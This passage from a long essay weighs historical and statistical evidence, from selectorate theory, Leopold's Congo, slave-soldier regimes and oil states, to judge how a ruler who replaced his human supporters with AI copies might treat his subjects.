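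The model also treats schools, clinics and free speech as a single kind of public good, which rulers supply or withhold together. But several East Asian governments provided schools and clinics while suppressing their opponents. Gallagher and Hanson argue that the theory rules out this combination by assumption. *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* also argues that the theory is circular, because it predicts political rights where many people take part in choosing the ruler, which usually means where political rights already exist. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* (2015) concludes that selectorate theory is "a blunt instrument" for understanding authoritarian rule.

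If these critics are right, it would matter a great deal whom a ruler copied, and counting the copies would not show this. Copies of an engineer who wanted the country to industrialise might push for technical schools, while copies of a bodyguard might push only for their own comfort.

The East Asian record is less reassuring than it might seem, though. According to Hanson and Gallagher, foreign threats and scarce resources pushed the region's elites to industrialise, and they needed healthy, educated workers to do it. In the model, a ruler whose revenue depends on the population needs the same kind of workers. A ruler whose copies ran the factories would not need such workers.

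### How spending changes over a ruler's tenure

A later paper, *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita 2023), uses the newer indicator to study 165 countries from 1970 to 2019. It starts from the idea that a new ruler doesn't yet know whom he can trust. Over the years he identifies and removes the supporters he distrusts. Those who remain grow more confident of keeping their places, so he can pay them less and still keep them loyal.

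Their regressions control for lasting differences between countries, so a country's history or climate can't explain the results. They measure public goods by how equally public services reach different political groups, and private goods by corruption in the public sector. The table compares the change in each outcome when a coalition goes from fairly small to fairly large with the change when a ruler goes from the first year in office to the tenth. It gives both changes in standard deviations, a measure of how much an outcome typically varies.

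| Outcome | Larger coalition | Ten years in office |
|---|---:|---:|
| Freedom of assembly | up 1.1 | down 0.17 |
| Public goods | up about 0.4 | down about 0.05 |
| Private goods as a share of the two | down about 0.25 | up about 0.05 |

Coalition size clearly matters more than time in office. But its strongest effect is on freedom of assembly, the outcome most similar to the indicator used to measure coalition size. A country where opposition parties can operate freely will almost always let people hold meetings, however many supporters its ruler needs. The effects on public services and corruption are smaller, but harder to dismiss for this reason.

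The effect of tenure is small, and for most outcomes it lost statistical significance when Melnick and colleagues compared each leader only with himself or herself at other times. But if their explanation is right, copying would speed up the process. A ruler who had tested the copies of his supporters in a hundred staged coups would know whom to trust on his first day, and might start with the meaner policies of a ruler in his tenth year.

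Rulers also seem to change the size of their coalitions when they feel threatened. In *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022) estimated the yearly risk of a coup or a revolution from conditions such as economic growth and the leader's health and time in office. They compared these estimates with changes in the coalition indicator over the surrounding three-year period, using 7,269 country-years from 162 countries. In a simple version of the analysis, a coup risk ten percentage points higher was associated with a fall of about 0.04 in the indicator, which runs from 0 to 1, while a revolution risk ten points higher was associated with a rise of about 0.014.

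So rulers who fear their own insiders tend to narrow their coalitions, and would presumably find copying most attractive. But the estimates of risk are rough: leaving aside lasting differences between countries, the models explain less than a tenth of the variation in coups, revolutions and changes of leader. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith expected this, because a ruler who sees a coup coming will usually act to prevent it. Their explanation is plausible, but the models would predict just as poorly if they had left out something important.

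### Asking experts who supports a regime

Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) tried to measure coalitions more directly in *Behind the Throne*. They surveyed roughly 1,000 country experts on which groups supported each of some 2,000 regimes between 1789 and 2020, and how large that support was. A group counts only if it backs the regime and its desertion would substantially raise the regime's chance of losing power. This is close to the idea of an essential supporter, but it applies to social groups, such as military officers or urban workers, and to the whole system of rule instead of one leader.

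By this measure, autocracies vary greatly in coalition size. In more than a tenth of the observations of military regimes, the support coalition is larger than in the typical dominant-party regime, although researchers usually assume that military regimes have smaller coalitions. Knutsen and colleagues conclude that estimating coalition size from institutions introduces considerable error. This criticism applies to the 2003 measures and, at least in part, to the newer indicator.

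The expert ratings also cast doubt on one of the strongest cases against selectorate theory. China in the 2000s scores about 1.7 for coalition size, above the average of 1.4 for democracies. If China's leaders depended on a coalition that large, their spending on development would fit the theory. But a farmer whose class helps keep the Communist Party in power may have no influence over who leads it, so a regime can have a broad base even when its ruler depends on a small coalition.

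The average support coalition in autocracies grew considerably between 1900 and 1980. A ruler who replaced his supporters with copies would reverse this long trend, and few recent cases would resemble his.

The same data provide an independent test of survival. *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* (Kiflemariam and Knutsen, 2026) summarises the results of *Who Rules?* (2025), a companion study by Knutsen's team. Regimes with larger coalitions lasted longer, and so did regimes whose supporters came from more social groups. An otherwise average regime with one supporting group had about a 10 per cent chance of breaking down in the following year, compared with less than 4 per cent for a regime with ten or more. The pattern also held among autocracies.

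This seems to contradict the 2003 finding that small coalitions keep leaders in office, but both could be true. A party can rule for a century while replacing its leader every few years, and a dictator can stay in power for decades even if his regime collapses when he dies. A ruler who cared only about his own time in office might reasonably ignore the risk to his successors.

Kiflemariam and Knutsen also report that larger coalitions go with fewer breakdowns through popular uprisings, but not with fewer military coups. A ruler who replaced a broad coalition with a few copied experts might therefore face a greater risk of uprisings, unless the copies were better than human soldiers at suppressing them. His coalition would also be about as uniform as a coalition can be. The evidence on diversity suggests that this could be a weakness, though that evidence comes from groups such as farmers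 and officers, who differ in what they can do for a regime as well as in what they think.

### Beyond the smallest coalitions on record

The smallest coalition size that experts could choose in the Norwegian data is about one per cent of the population or less. In a country of 10 million people, a coalition of 100,000, Karsia's original coalition of 40 and a coalition of three would all fall into that category. The experts' ratings were also less certain for very small coalitions than for medium-sized ones. The data are therefore least informative about the very small coalitions that copying would make possible.

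The illustrative model has a selectorate of 10,000, so going from 3,000 supporters to 300 reduces the coalition from 30 per cent of the selectorate to 3 per cent. The data include coalitions of both sizes. But coalitions of 30 and of three both fall in the lowest category, so no existing dataset can test the model's prediction that going from 30 supporters to three makes little difference to what the ruler keeps.

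Some of the theory's assumptions fail for coalitions this small. Melnick and colleagues treat the coalition as a mass of people in which no individual decides the outcome, and they note that a large finite number of supporters would give similar results. A coalition of three would give different results because any one supporter could be decisive.

The predictions about copying therefore have very different amounts of evidence behind them:

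| Prediction | Support |
|---|---|
| Governments with broad coalitions provide more public goods | Data from many countries, with a dispute over how much of this is an effect of democracy or wealth |
| Among autocracies, those with narrower coalitions provide fewer public goods | Some data, with major exceptions in East Asia |
| Rulers who fear a coup narrow their coalitions | One large study by the theory's authors |
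| Supporters who are easy to replace accept less | Mainly the model |
| Going from 30 supporters to three changes little | Only the model |
| A ruler who needs nobody keeps nearly all of a fixed revenue | Only the model |
| Copies of one person behave as a single supporter | No data, and the model doesn't address it |

Copying would also change coalition size in a way that no government in the data has experienced. Past rulers with narrow coalitions have often governed poor countries with weak courts and little schooling, and regressions can only partly separate these conditions from coalition size. A ruler who copied his supporters in a rich country would start with good hospitals and an educated public. Public services might decline slowly, so the data could overstate the harm in the first few years. The data could also understate the harm later, because every narrow coalition so far has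 included people with families, home towns and friends outside the palace, who had some reason to care whether the local hospital stayed open.

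## Comparing rulers who replaced broad support with narrow support

No government in the data copied its supporters, but some rulers found other ways to stop depending on the people they governed. King Leopold II of Belgium acquired a second country whose inhabitants had no say over him. Muslim sultans bought or conscripted boys from elsewhere and trained them as soldiers, which reduced the sultans' need to bargain with powerful local families. The governments of oil states get their revenue from exports that take few workers to produce. In each case the ruler could do without a different group of people, and we know what then happened to that group and to the ruler.

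### One king, two countries

Leopold became king of the Belgians in 1865. From 1885 to 1908 he was also sovereign of the Congo Free State, which he ran as his personal property. Bueno de Mesquita (2007), in *Leopold II and the Selectorate*, treats this as a nearly perfect natural experiment, because the same man, with the same character and upbringing, ruled two countries at the same time under different institutions.

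In Belgium, Leopold could dismiss ministers and hold up bills, but he needed governments with a majority in parliament. The electorate was small by modern standards, at first only 137,000 people out of nearly six million. Belgium was still more democratic than the average European state of the time, and in 1893 all adult men got at least one vote, with some getting more. Bueno de Mesquita credits Leopold with supporting a large road and railway building programme in 1886 to relieve unemployment. The king also backed an 1889 law that banned employing children under twelve and limited older children to twelve hours of work a day.

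Coalition size does not fully explain these reforms. Riots had spread through Belgium's industrial towns in 1886, and in 1893 a general strike pushed parliament into widening the vote. Most of the workers who benefited had been outside the electorate and were not essential to any government, but their unrest could frighten one.

In the Congo, Leopold depended on far fewer people, mainly the officers of the Force Publique, the commissioners who ran the districts and the companies that sold the rubber. *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021) describes how the rubber system worked. In 1891 and 1892 Leopold declared the land and its raw materials state property and granted large areas to private companies. He held a majority stake in the two biggest rubber companies, Abir and Anversoise. Their agents counted the men in each village and made each man deliver about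 four kilograms of dried rubber every two weeks. Around Baringa, collecting that much took about ten days out of every fourteen.

Armed sentries enforced the quotas. The companies usually recruited them from other parts of the Congo, because outsiders were more willing to use violence against the villagers. Sentries whipped, imprisoned or killed men who fell short, and held their families hostage. They had to turn in a human hand for every bullet they used. Village chiefs who did not cooperate lost their positions and sometimes their lives. In July 1902 the company was holding prisoner 44 chiefs from the villages around a single post.

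Nobody knows how many people died. The Congo had no census until 1924, and estimates of the fall in population range from 1.2 million to 10 million. Bueno de Mesquita writes that the regime may have killed as many as ten million people, but this figure is the highest estimate of the fall in population and counts all of it as killing. Sanderson, in *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge*, worked backwards from the better records of the 1950s to estimate the population as far back as 1885. In later work he put the fall at between one and five million and thought the lower figure most plausible. Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, attributes the depopulation to infertility caused by disease.

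Disease and hunger probably killed more people than direct violence did, but the rubber system made both worse. Men who spent most of their time in the forest couldn't clear new fields, and soldiers carried infections between districts.

### Racism, distance and rubber

Leopold's coalition in the Congo was small from the start, but his policy changed after a few years. *Conclusions générales*, the closing chapter of a University of Louvain doctoral thesis, argues that until 1892 his government did not break with the Berlin Act, the 1885 treaty promising free trade and protection for the Congolese. By then Leopold was deep in debt and had failed to finance the state with loans. Meanwhile, the inflatable tyre had created a huge demand for rubber. The Free State's income from its lands rose from about 150,000 francs in 1890 to more than 18 million in 1901. Because his coalition was so small,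 nobody in the Congo could stop Leopold once forced labour became profitable, but he had ruled with the same coalition for years without setting up anything like the rubber system.

Bueno de Mesquita mainly argues against the view that racism explains what happened in the Congo under Leopold. He compares Leopold with Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the same country from 1965 to 1997 with a small coalition and relied largely on money from copper and foreign aid. Mobutu was Congolese, and his regime was also corrupt and brutal. The comparison shows that a ruler could plunder the Congo without racism, but it doesn't rule out that racism influenced Leopold.

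Other colonial powers are a bigger problem for the theory. Lowes and Montero point out that all the major ones granted concessions to private companies, including Britain and France, whose governments answered to large electorates at home. Public goods for a large coalition normally benefit people outside it too, but an honest court in Paris did not help a villager in the French Congo, where the authorities soon adopted Leopold's concession system. Colonial subjects lived too far away to benefit from the public goods that voters received at home, and racism made it easier for voters to ignore the difference.

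Leopold never visited the Congo, and distance also weakened his control over his own officials. According to *Conclusions générales*, he needed his district commissioners, who had considerable autonomy, and the government in Brussels demanded results without specifying the methods. Around 1900 he generally received only summaries and took little interest in anything but the revenue and a territorial claim on the upper Nile. Men in the Force Publique earned low salaries and large commissions, so they had good reason to go further than Brussels had ordered.

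Belgium's takeover of the Congo in 1908 might be a better test than Mobutu's rule. The colony's rulers were still European and far away, but they now answered to parliament. Conditions improved considerably, although the new administration still used taxes and compulsory work to make people labour. The test is imperfect because the wild rubber in the main concessions had nearly run out by 1905, so the old methods would have brought in much less anyway.

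There were also large differences within the Congo, which the size of Leopold's coalition can't explain because he ruled all of it. The boundaries of the Abir and Anversoise concessions followed river basins that Europeans had barely explored, so villages just inside them were otherwise much like villages just outside. Lowes and Montero compared people on either side using surveys from 2007 and 2014. The companies had been there for only 14 years, but about a century after they left, people inside the old concessions had less education, less wealth and worse health. In a separate survey, villages inside were 35 percentage points less likely to have elected their chief, and the chiefs did less to maintain roads and schools.

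Leopold's supporters in the Congo never overthrew him. Foreign campaigners, British diplomats and the Belgian parliament forced him to give up the territory. Bueno de Mesquita adds that Leopold gave way only once people knew he was terminally ill and so could not keep rewarding his backers for long.

Like Leopold, a ruler with copies would have enforcers with no ties to the people they controlled. But collecting rubber took very little equipment and a great deal of labour, so the companies used terror to make villagers do it. A ruler whose copies did the work would not need forced labour. His subjects would be more likely to suffer from neglect, or to lose land and electricity that he wanted for his machines.

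### Soldiers from somewhere else

A mamluk was a slave soldier, typically a boy whom traders had bought on the steppes north of the Black Sea or, later, in the Caucasus. He converted to Islam, trained for years in his owner's barracks and usually gained his freedom at the end. He had no land or relatives in the country, and he owed his career to his master. A ruler with enough mamluks needed the officers of the slave regiments rather than the tribal leaders and local notables who could raise troops of their own.

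The caliph al-Mu'tasim built up a guard of Turkish slave soldiers in the 830s and moved his capital from Baghdad to Samarra, partly because the guards kept clashing with Baghdad's residents. The guard's officers soon learned how much he needed them. In 861 Turkish officers murdered his son, the caliph al-Mutawakkil. Four more caliphs reigned in the next nine years, and the soldiers brought down at least three of them.

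In Egypt the soldiers took the throne. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub had bought a large regiment of Kipchak Turks and housed it on an island in the Nile. He died in November 1249, during a French invasion that his mamluks then helped to defeat. His son Turanshah succeeded him and began giving the best posts to his own followers. In May 1250 his father's mamluks killed him and put al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, on the throne. Within months it passed to a mamluk commander, Aybak. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

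The new rulers went on importing boys and largely kept mamluks' sons out of the military elite so that the soldiers wouldn't become a local aristocracy. This did not make the sultans much safer, because each inherited commanders whom earlier sultans had trained. Al-Nasir Muhammad lost the throne twice before his third reign, which began in 1310 and lasted three decades. After he died in 1341, twelve of his descendants followed him in about forty years, mostly as figureheads for rival commanders.

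Much of Egypt's land revenue went to support the army, but sultans and commanders also funded public services. Sultan Qalawun founded a hospital in Cairo in the 1280s that treated rich and poor, and many commanders endowed schools and fountains. They were motivated partly by piety and partly by a wish to provide for their children. A mamluk could not leave his post or its land revenue to his children, but he could set up a charitable foundation and appoint them to run it.

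The Ottoman sultans recruited their infantry, the Janissaries, partly from within the empire. From the late fourteenth century, the sultans' officials took boys from Christian families, mostly in the Balkans, and raised them as Muslims in the sultan's service. For a long time the rules barred Janissaries from marrying or working at a trade. By the seventeenth century many had wives and shops and were enrolling their sons in the corps, so they had acquired the local ties the system was supposed to prevent.

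The Janissaries also defended their position against sultans who wanted to replace them. In 1622 a rumour spread that Osman II, then 17, planned to recruit a new army in Anatolia and Syria. The Janissaries rebelled and deposed him, and his captors killed him. In 1807 they backed a revolt that removed Selim III, who had been building a European-style army alongside theirs. Mahmud II came to the throne the next year and waited until 1826 to act. By then he had loyal gunners and the support of the religious leaders. When the Janissaries mutinied against his plans for a new corps, he shelled their barracks and abolished their corps. Osman's death shows why a ruler would want to keep plans to copy his generals secret.

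These stories could be exceptions, since historians write more about murdered sultans than about those who died naturally. To look for a general pattern, Blaydes and Chaney (2013) compared how long rulers stayed in power in the Muslim world and Western Europe before 1500, using reign lengths from standard lists of dynasties. Reigns were similarly long in both regions in the eighth century, but those of Christian kings then grew longer relative to those of Muslim sultans. They also checked whether conquest or revolt had ended each reign and found a similar pattern, with the regions diverging after about 1000.

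Their explanation is that European kings had to raise armies through lords who held land and castles and could refuse to fight. Kings therefore had to bargain with these lords and accept limits on royal power, and these limits made their rule more stable. A sultan with slave soldiers could ignore his local notables. The notables stayed weak, so nobody could restrain him or protect him from his own troops.

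The comparison can't prove that slave soldiers caused the difference. Many European kingdoms also adopted a rule that the eldest son inherits the throne, which gave brothers and cousins less reason to fight over it, and the Muslim world suffered more from invasions by steppe peoples. Historians also disagree about how suddenly power in Europe passed to local lords.

Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the claim in *The Logic of Political Survival* that leaders last longest when they draw a small coalition from a large pool. The slave markets gave sultans a very large pool of replacements. But because recruits took years to train and a mutiny could be over in a day, the regiments in the capital were still essential.

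A ruler could replace copies much faster, and resets would keep them from forming local ties as the Janissaries did. But neither would solve Turanshah's problem. Copies of a general who was devoted to one president might feel no particular loyalty to his successor, and could stay devoted to the first president after his death for as long as anyone ran them. A president who wanted to hand power to his daughter might have to find a second general and copy him too.

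### Living on oil

A ruler with oil still needs soldiers and officials, but he may no longer need taxpayers. Before Kuwait had oil, its ruling family relied on taxes and duties from the merchants who ran the pearl fleet and the import trade. In 1938 the merchants were strong enough to make the emir accept an elected council, although he dissolved it within months. Kuwait began exporting oil in 1946, after which the emirs could do without the merchants' money. They gave the merchants contracts and protected markets, and filled the most important ministries with their relatives. They gave ordinary citizens free schools and hospitals, as well as government jobs.

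Political scientists disagree about whether oil generally keeps autocrats in power. The claim that it does is one version of the "resource curse", the idea that natural wealth harms the countries that have it. Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian regimes more durable and increases some kinds of corruption. Under certain conditions, petroleum is also associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries.

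Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argued that earlier studies had mistaken lasting differences between countries for an effect of oil. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been an autocracy without oil. They assembled data going back to 1800 and found no general tendency for individual countries to become less democratic as their own resource wealth grew. They also followed 53 countries that relied on natural resources and concluded that at most eight had suffered from the resource curse.

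Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until the 1970s a handful of foreign companies took most of the profits from oil in developing countries. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the money began to reach the rulers. Andersen and Ross compared how often autocracies became democratic before and after this change:

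| Period | Countries with at least $100 of oil and gas per person a year, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| 1940 to 1980 | Became democratic at almost exactly the same rate |
| After 1980 | Became democratic at less than half the rate |

With a threshold of $500 instead of $100, countries below it became democratic five times as often after 1980 as those above it. Andersen and Ross also objected that the study of 53 countries had no comparison group. Oil states had become slightly more democratic over time, but states without oil had moved much further toward democracy.

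The timing is the best evidence that oil money itself matters, because oil under the ground made no visible difference until rulers could spend the proceeds. The result also holds after allowing for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes from year to year. But six of the eleven countries that were already significant producers in 1960 and remained so are on the Persian Gulf and have more in common than oil, so the result could still reflect something that happened in that region after 1980.

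Cause and effect may also run the other way. *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010), a post from NYU's Development Research Institute, describes work by Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte. They found that conflict and bad institutions leave countries dependent on natural resources, presumably because other industries fail there. They also found that countries with abundant resources tended to have better institutions and faster growth. Andersen and Ross avoid much of this problem by measuring oil per person instead of its share of the economy.

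### Generous monarchs and a democracy with oil

Whether an oil state becomes democratic is a separate question from how well it treats its people. The Gulf monarchies have small ruling circles and plenty of oil, so the selectorate model predicts very little public spending. But they provide services that many democracies don't.

One reason is that they have few citizens relative to their wealth. Suppose a ruler has 300,000 citizens and $50 billion a year from gas. He could spend $50,000 on each citizen and still keep 70 per cent of the money. In a country of 10 million citizens, the same total would provide only $1,500 each. The services are also less public than they look, because only about a tenth of residents in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates are citizens, and the migrants who do most of the work get much less. A benefit that a government can withhold from most residents is closer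 to a private good than a road is.

Gulf rulers also have reason to fear their citizens. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, the king of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on jobs, pay and housing. This fits the versions of selectorate theory in which the population can rebel. Some rulers may also spend out of generosity. Bueno de Mesquita cites Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew as a civic-minded autocrat but thinks such rulers are rare. Citizens who depend on a ruler's fear or goodwill have little protection if it fades. In May 2024 the emir of Kuwait suspended the elected parliament for up to four years.

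Oil money does not always keep a ruler in power. In late 1978, during mass protests against the shah of Iran, striking oil workers cut production to a fraction of its normal level. The shah left the country in January 1979, and the army declared itself neutral a few weeks later. Chávez survived a similar strike in Venezuela, where the army continued to support him. Even when an industry needs few workers, those workers can have considerable power if other people are also trying to overthrow the ruler.

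Norway had parliamentary government from 1884 and universal suffrage from 1913, long before it found its first big oil field in 1969. The oil money therefore went to governments that voters could dismiss, and since the 1990s Norway has saved most of it in a national fund. *Natural Resources* (van der Ploeg, 2011) names Norway and Botswana as resource-rich countries that have done well. Botswana also held elections before its diamond mines opened. Both cases fit the model, in which a ruler with 3,000 supporters maintains most public spending even if his income no longer depends on the population.

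Norway's example is only limited reassurance about copying, however, because copied supporters in command of the army and the police might let a prime minister stay in office after losing an election. Oil made Norwegian governments rich, but it gave no prime minister a way to do that.

### What the three cases suggest about copies

| | Leopold in the Congo | Sultans with slave soldiers | Gulf oil monarchs |
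|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the ruler could ignore | The Congolese, except as labour | Local notables | Merchants and other taxpayers |
| Whom he needed instead | Officers, district commissioners and rubber companies | Officers of the slave regiments | Relatives, security forces and oil workers |
| What his subjects got | Forced labour and almost no services | Heavy taxes and some charity | Generous services, mainly for citizens |
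| What happened to him | Outsiders made him give up the colony | His soldiers often deposed him | He usually stayed in power |

Each of these rulers had a narrow coalition, but their subjects' lives were very different, so narrow support alone doesn't predict how badly a ruler will behave. His behaviour also depends on what he wants from the population and what they can do to him. Leopold wanted labour from people who could not reach him. Gulf rulers live among their citizens and want little from them except quiet.

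A president who replaced his soldiers and officials with copies might want as little from his subjects as a Gulf ruler does. But if he governed a large country, each person would get only a small share of what he gave away, and if copies ran the police, he would have less reason to fear a revolt. His subjects would have to rely more on his goodwill than Kuwaitis do.

The colonial cases also suggest that a broad coalition of copies might do little to protect the human population, just as French voters did little to protect people in the French Congo. Even if the president had to please many copies, the public goods they wanted might be of no use to anyone else. Copies would care about reliable electricity, secure data centres and honest rules for sharing out running time. People would benefit from the electricity if there was enough to go round, but copies have no need of clean water or hospitals.

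Each of these rulers still depended on some group that he could not lose entirely. Leopold needed villagers to collect rubber, the sultans needed peasants to pay for their armies, and oil monarchs still need human soldiers. Cheap enough copies could replace all of these people, so the historical cases may understate how far a ruler could reduce his dependence on others.

The sultans' experience suggests that the ruler might be less safe than he expected. They chose soldiers with no other loyalties, and this worked well against local rivals. But it also put most of the armed force in the capital under a few officers who knew one another, with no independent lords nearby to take the sultan's side. A president who dismissed his human generals and governors would give up the same protection. If the people who ran his machines turned against him, he would have nobody else to turn to for help.

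## Checking what else restrains a ruler

Coalition size left much unexplained about Leopold, the sultans and the Gulf monarchs. A ruler may also treat people decently because he lives off their taxes, fears a revolt, has to keep up with a rival state or wishes them well. Copying his key supporters could weaken most of these restraints, some much sooner than others, though it would not remove them directly.

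### What a ruler gains from prosperous subjects

In "Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development" (1993), the economist Mancur Olson explained why even a purely selfish ruler might govern tolerably. He compared rulers to bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he finds and moves on, so his victims have little reason to produce more than they can hide. A stationary bandit keeps other bandits out and robs the same people every year. He does better by taking only part of what they produce. He also gains by paying for roads and public order, because he will take part of the extra output. Olson called this stake in everyone's prosperity an encompassing interest. His example was Feng Yuxiang, a warlord in 1920s China who put down roving bandits and taxed the people he protected.

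Martin McGuire and Olson put the idea into mathematical form in "The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule" (1996). Suppose a country would produce $200 billion a year without taxes, and each percentage point of tax discourages enough work to cut output by $2 billion. At a rate of 50 per cent, output is $100 billion and the ruler collects $50 billion. At 40 or 60 per cent he would collect only $48 billion. He therefore stops at 50 per cent even if nobody could prevent him from taking more. Since he gets half of any extra output, he will also pay for any project that raises output by more than twice its cost.

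A ruler whose supporters have farms and businesses in the same economy has a reason to tax less. If he governed purely for a coalition that earned a quarter of the country's income, the best tax rate would be 33 per cent, because a higher one would cost his supporters more in earnings than they gained from the treasury. Copies on the ruler's own machines have no farms or businesses, so replacing the coalition with them would push the rate back towards 50 per cent, even if the population still did all the work.

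Suppose copies gradually take over the work while total output stays at $100 billion. The ruler takes half of what people produce and all that copies produce, after running costs. The table shows how two events would affect him. In one, an epidemic cuts people's output by a fifth. In the other, he moves electricity from the towns to his data centres, which also cuts people's output by a fifth but raises the copies' output by a twentieth.

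| Copies' share of output | Ruler's revenue | Cost to him of the epidemic | Effect on him of moving the electricity |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | $50 billion | $10 billion (20% of revenue) | loses $10 billion |
| 50% | $75 billion | $5 billion (7%) | loses $2.5 billion |
| 75% | $87.5 billion | $2.5 billion (3%) | gains $1.25 billion |
| 90% | $95 billion | $1 billion (1%) | gains $3.5 billion |

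Once copies produce more than two thirds of output, the ruler profits from cutting off the towns. When the copies' share is 75 per cent, he profits even though the country as a whole gets poorer, because people lose $5 billion of output and the copies add only $3.75 billion.

The result is different if copies add to people's output instead of replacing it. Suppose people still produce $100 billion and copies produce another $900 billion. The epidemic would still cost the ruler $10 billion, so he would pay up to that much to prevent it. But moving the electricity would now bring him $35 billion. As the copies' output grew, he would therefore keep his reason to protect people's health but have less reason to leave them anything the machines could also use, such as power, land and cooling water.

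Olson also thought a ruler's restraint depends on how long he expects to last. A stationary bandit who expects to lose his territory next month will rob it like a roving one. If copies made a coup less likely, the ruler would expect to last longer and might be gentler, as long as people still produced most of what he taxed. In this one respect, taxpayers could be better off in the early stage of copying than under a general who fears being overthrown.

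Douglass North and two colleagues objected that Olson treats the state as a single actor and ignores the bargaining inside a ruling coalition, which selectorate theory studies. A state run by copies who wanted whatever the ruler wanted would be closer to Olson's single actor than real states are.

### Income from copies and income from oil

Several writers on AI have compared a state funded by machines' work to one funded by oil. *Gradual Disempowerment* adds that collecting taxes depends on most people paying without constant coercion. A state that taxes its citizens therefore has to keep some of their goodwill, which it would not need to get revenue from an oil well or a data centre full of copies.

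In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a worst case in which AI and robots replace both skilled and unskilled workers, leaving the elite with no material interest in whether other people are healthy or productive. He thinks this could be worse than feudalism, because a feudal lord needed peasants, a steward and a blacksmith, and lived among them, while an owner of robots could live apart from everyone.

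Carvalho also describes how the state could lose tax revenue. A family that owns a car factory might convert it to make robots that grow the family's food and clean its house. The family would no longer sell cars or pay wages, so the state would have far less to tax. If private owners ran most of a country's copies, the ruler could lose revenue in the same way. He would then have to please those owners or seize their machines.

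Income that needs few workers lets a ruler neglect people but does not make him do it, and oil states have used their money too differently for the comparison to settle the matter. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, name Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as countries that live on oil while most of their citizens are in "abject poverty". For Oman, at least, this is hard to reconcile with the figures in Eibl and Hertog (2023), *From Rents to Welfare*. Infant mortality there fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea had about the same resource income per person, slightly above $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, but its infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Each country had the same autocrat for most of that time.

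Most statistical studies find that resource income is associated with worse health and education. But Eibl and Hertog point out that many of these studies compare oil states with other countries that have the same GDP per person. Oil inflates GDP, so the comparison is with countries that became rich by other means and usually have better schools. It would be fairer to compare an oil state with the country it would have been without oil, which would probably be poorer.

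Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* uses Norway and the Congo to illustrate how differently resource-rich states can turn out. One reader replied that the two countries differ in too many other ways to show what good institutions can do. The reader also doubted that AI could do every job without becoming dangerous, or that a handful of owners would stay in control of it. A similar doubt applies to copies, since a ruler can live off them only while they keep working for him.

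Irwin and colleagues propose that each government tax the use of AI within its country. This could replace lost income tax revenue. But the money would still come from the machines' work, so the tax alone would not restore a ruler's interest in his people's health. Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt the tax while they still have reasons to respond to citizens. Later, a ruler who no longer needed anyone could collect the tax and keep the money.

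### The threat of revolt

In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model of revolt, income that does not depend on the population lets a ruler ban meetings without losing tax revenue, but it also gives rebels more to win. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two effects interact.

Suppose a citizen considers the risk of prison or injury in a revolt as bad as losing $500, and would gain $10,000 if the revolt succeeded. With free assembly, the revolt has a 10 per cent chance of success, so joining is worth $1,000 and she joins. If the ruler bans meetings and the chance falls to 1 per cent, joining is worth only $100 and she stays at home. If copies then make the state ten times richer, her gain from a successful revolt rises to $100,000, and even a 1 per cent chance is worth $1,000. She is willing to rebel again, so the ruler has to share some of the money or reduce the chance of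 success further.

The example assumes that only those who took part would share the gains. If everyone benefited, many people might stay at home and leave the danger to others, as Olson described in 1965. Real movements have to overcome this problem with loyalty, anger or organisation, which is one reason rulers fear free assembly.

Copied police could make a revolt much less likely to succeed. *Gradual Disempowerment* observes that a government cannot do too much harm to the communities its soldiers come from, because the soldiers might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. A thousand copies of one detective all come from the same family and town, so harm to other communities would be less likely to turn them against the ruler. They might still object to an order, but the ruler could have tested for that beforehand. Carvalho cites research on local governments in China, which responded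 to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems and reduced it. Assigning a copy of a detective to every few cameras could add judgement, since the copy might notice, for instance, that six people who had never met were suddenly visiting the same flat.

Oil states offer some evidence about which threats make rulers generous. Eibl and Hertog began with Oman, where the sultan faced a rebellion in the 1960s and 1970s, and then tested their explanation on data from around the world. In oil-rich countries that faced an organised movement seeking to take over the central government, secondary school enrolment 15 years later was 15 percentage points higher than in those that did not, and access to health care and education was less unequal. The evidence on primary schools was mixed.

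Separatist movements did not have this effect, and neither did threats in countries without oil. Eibl and Hertog think rulers treat separatism as a military problem because better hospitals seldom satisfy people who want their own state. Rulers without oil may want to buy off their opponents but often cannot afford to. A ruler with copies could easily afford it, so financially he would resemble the sultan of Oman.

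A ruler with reliable copied police could use force more safely than the sultan could. Eibl and Hertog argue that repression is risky partly because the security forces may defect, which makes welfare more attractive to a ruler with money. Police who would not defect would remove much of that risk. An oil monarch's generosity is therefore a poor guide to what a ruler with such police would do, even if both were equally rich and unpopular.

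Existing services might survive for a while anyway, especially if the police were still human, because cutting welfare programmes gives opponents a cause to rally around.

New technology could also help rebels. Some analysts expect groups outside government to obtain fully autonomous weapons within two decades. If so, a ruler might again have to appease people he could not easily disarm. Those people would be in danger too, because anyone who wanted to kill at random could also get the weapons.

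### Soldiers, workers and the vote

If rulers gave people rights mainly because they feared a popular threat, copied police would endanger those rights directly. If rulers gave them because they needed soldiers or skilled workers, the danger would come later, from whatever replaced those soldiers and workers. Von Knebel (2026) reviews research on why elites agreed to share power in *Tearing at the Seams?*, and asks how automation would affect each reason.

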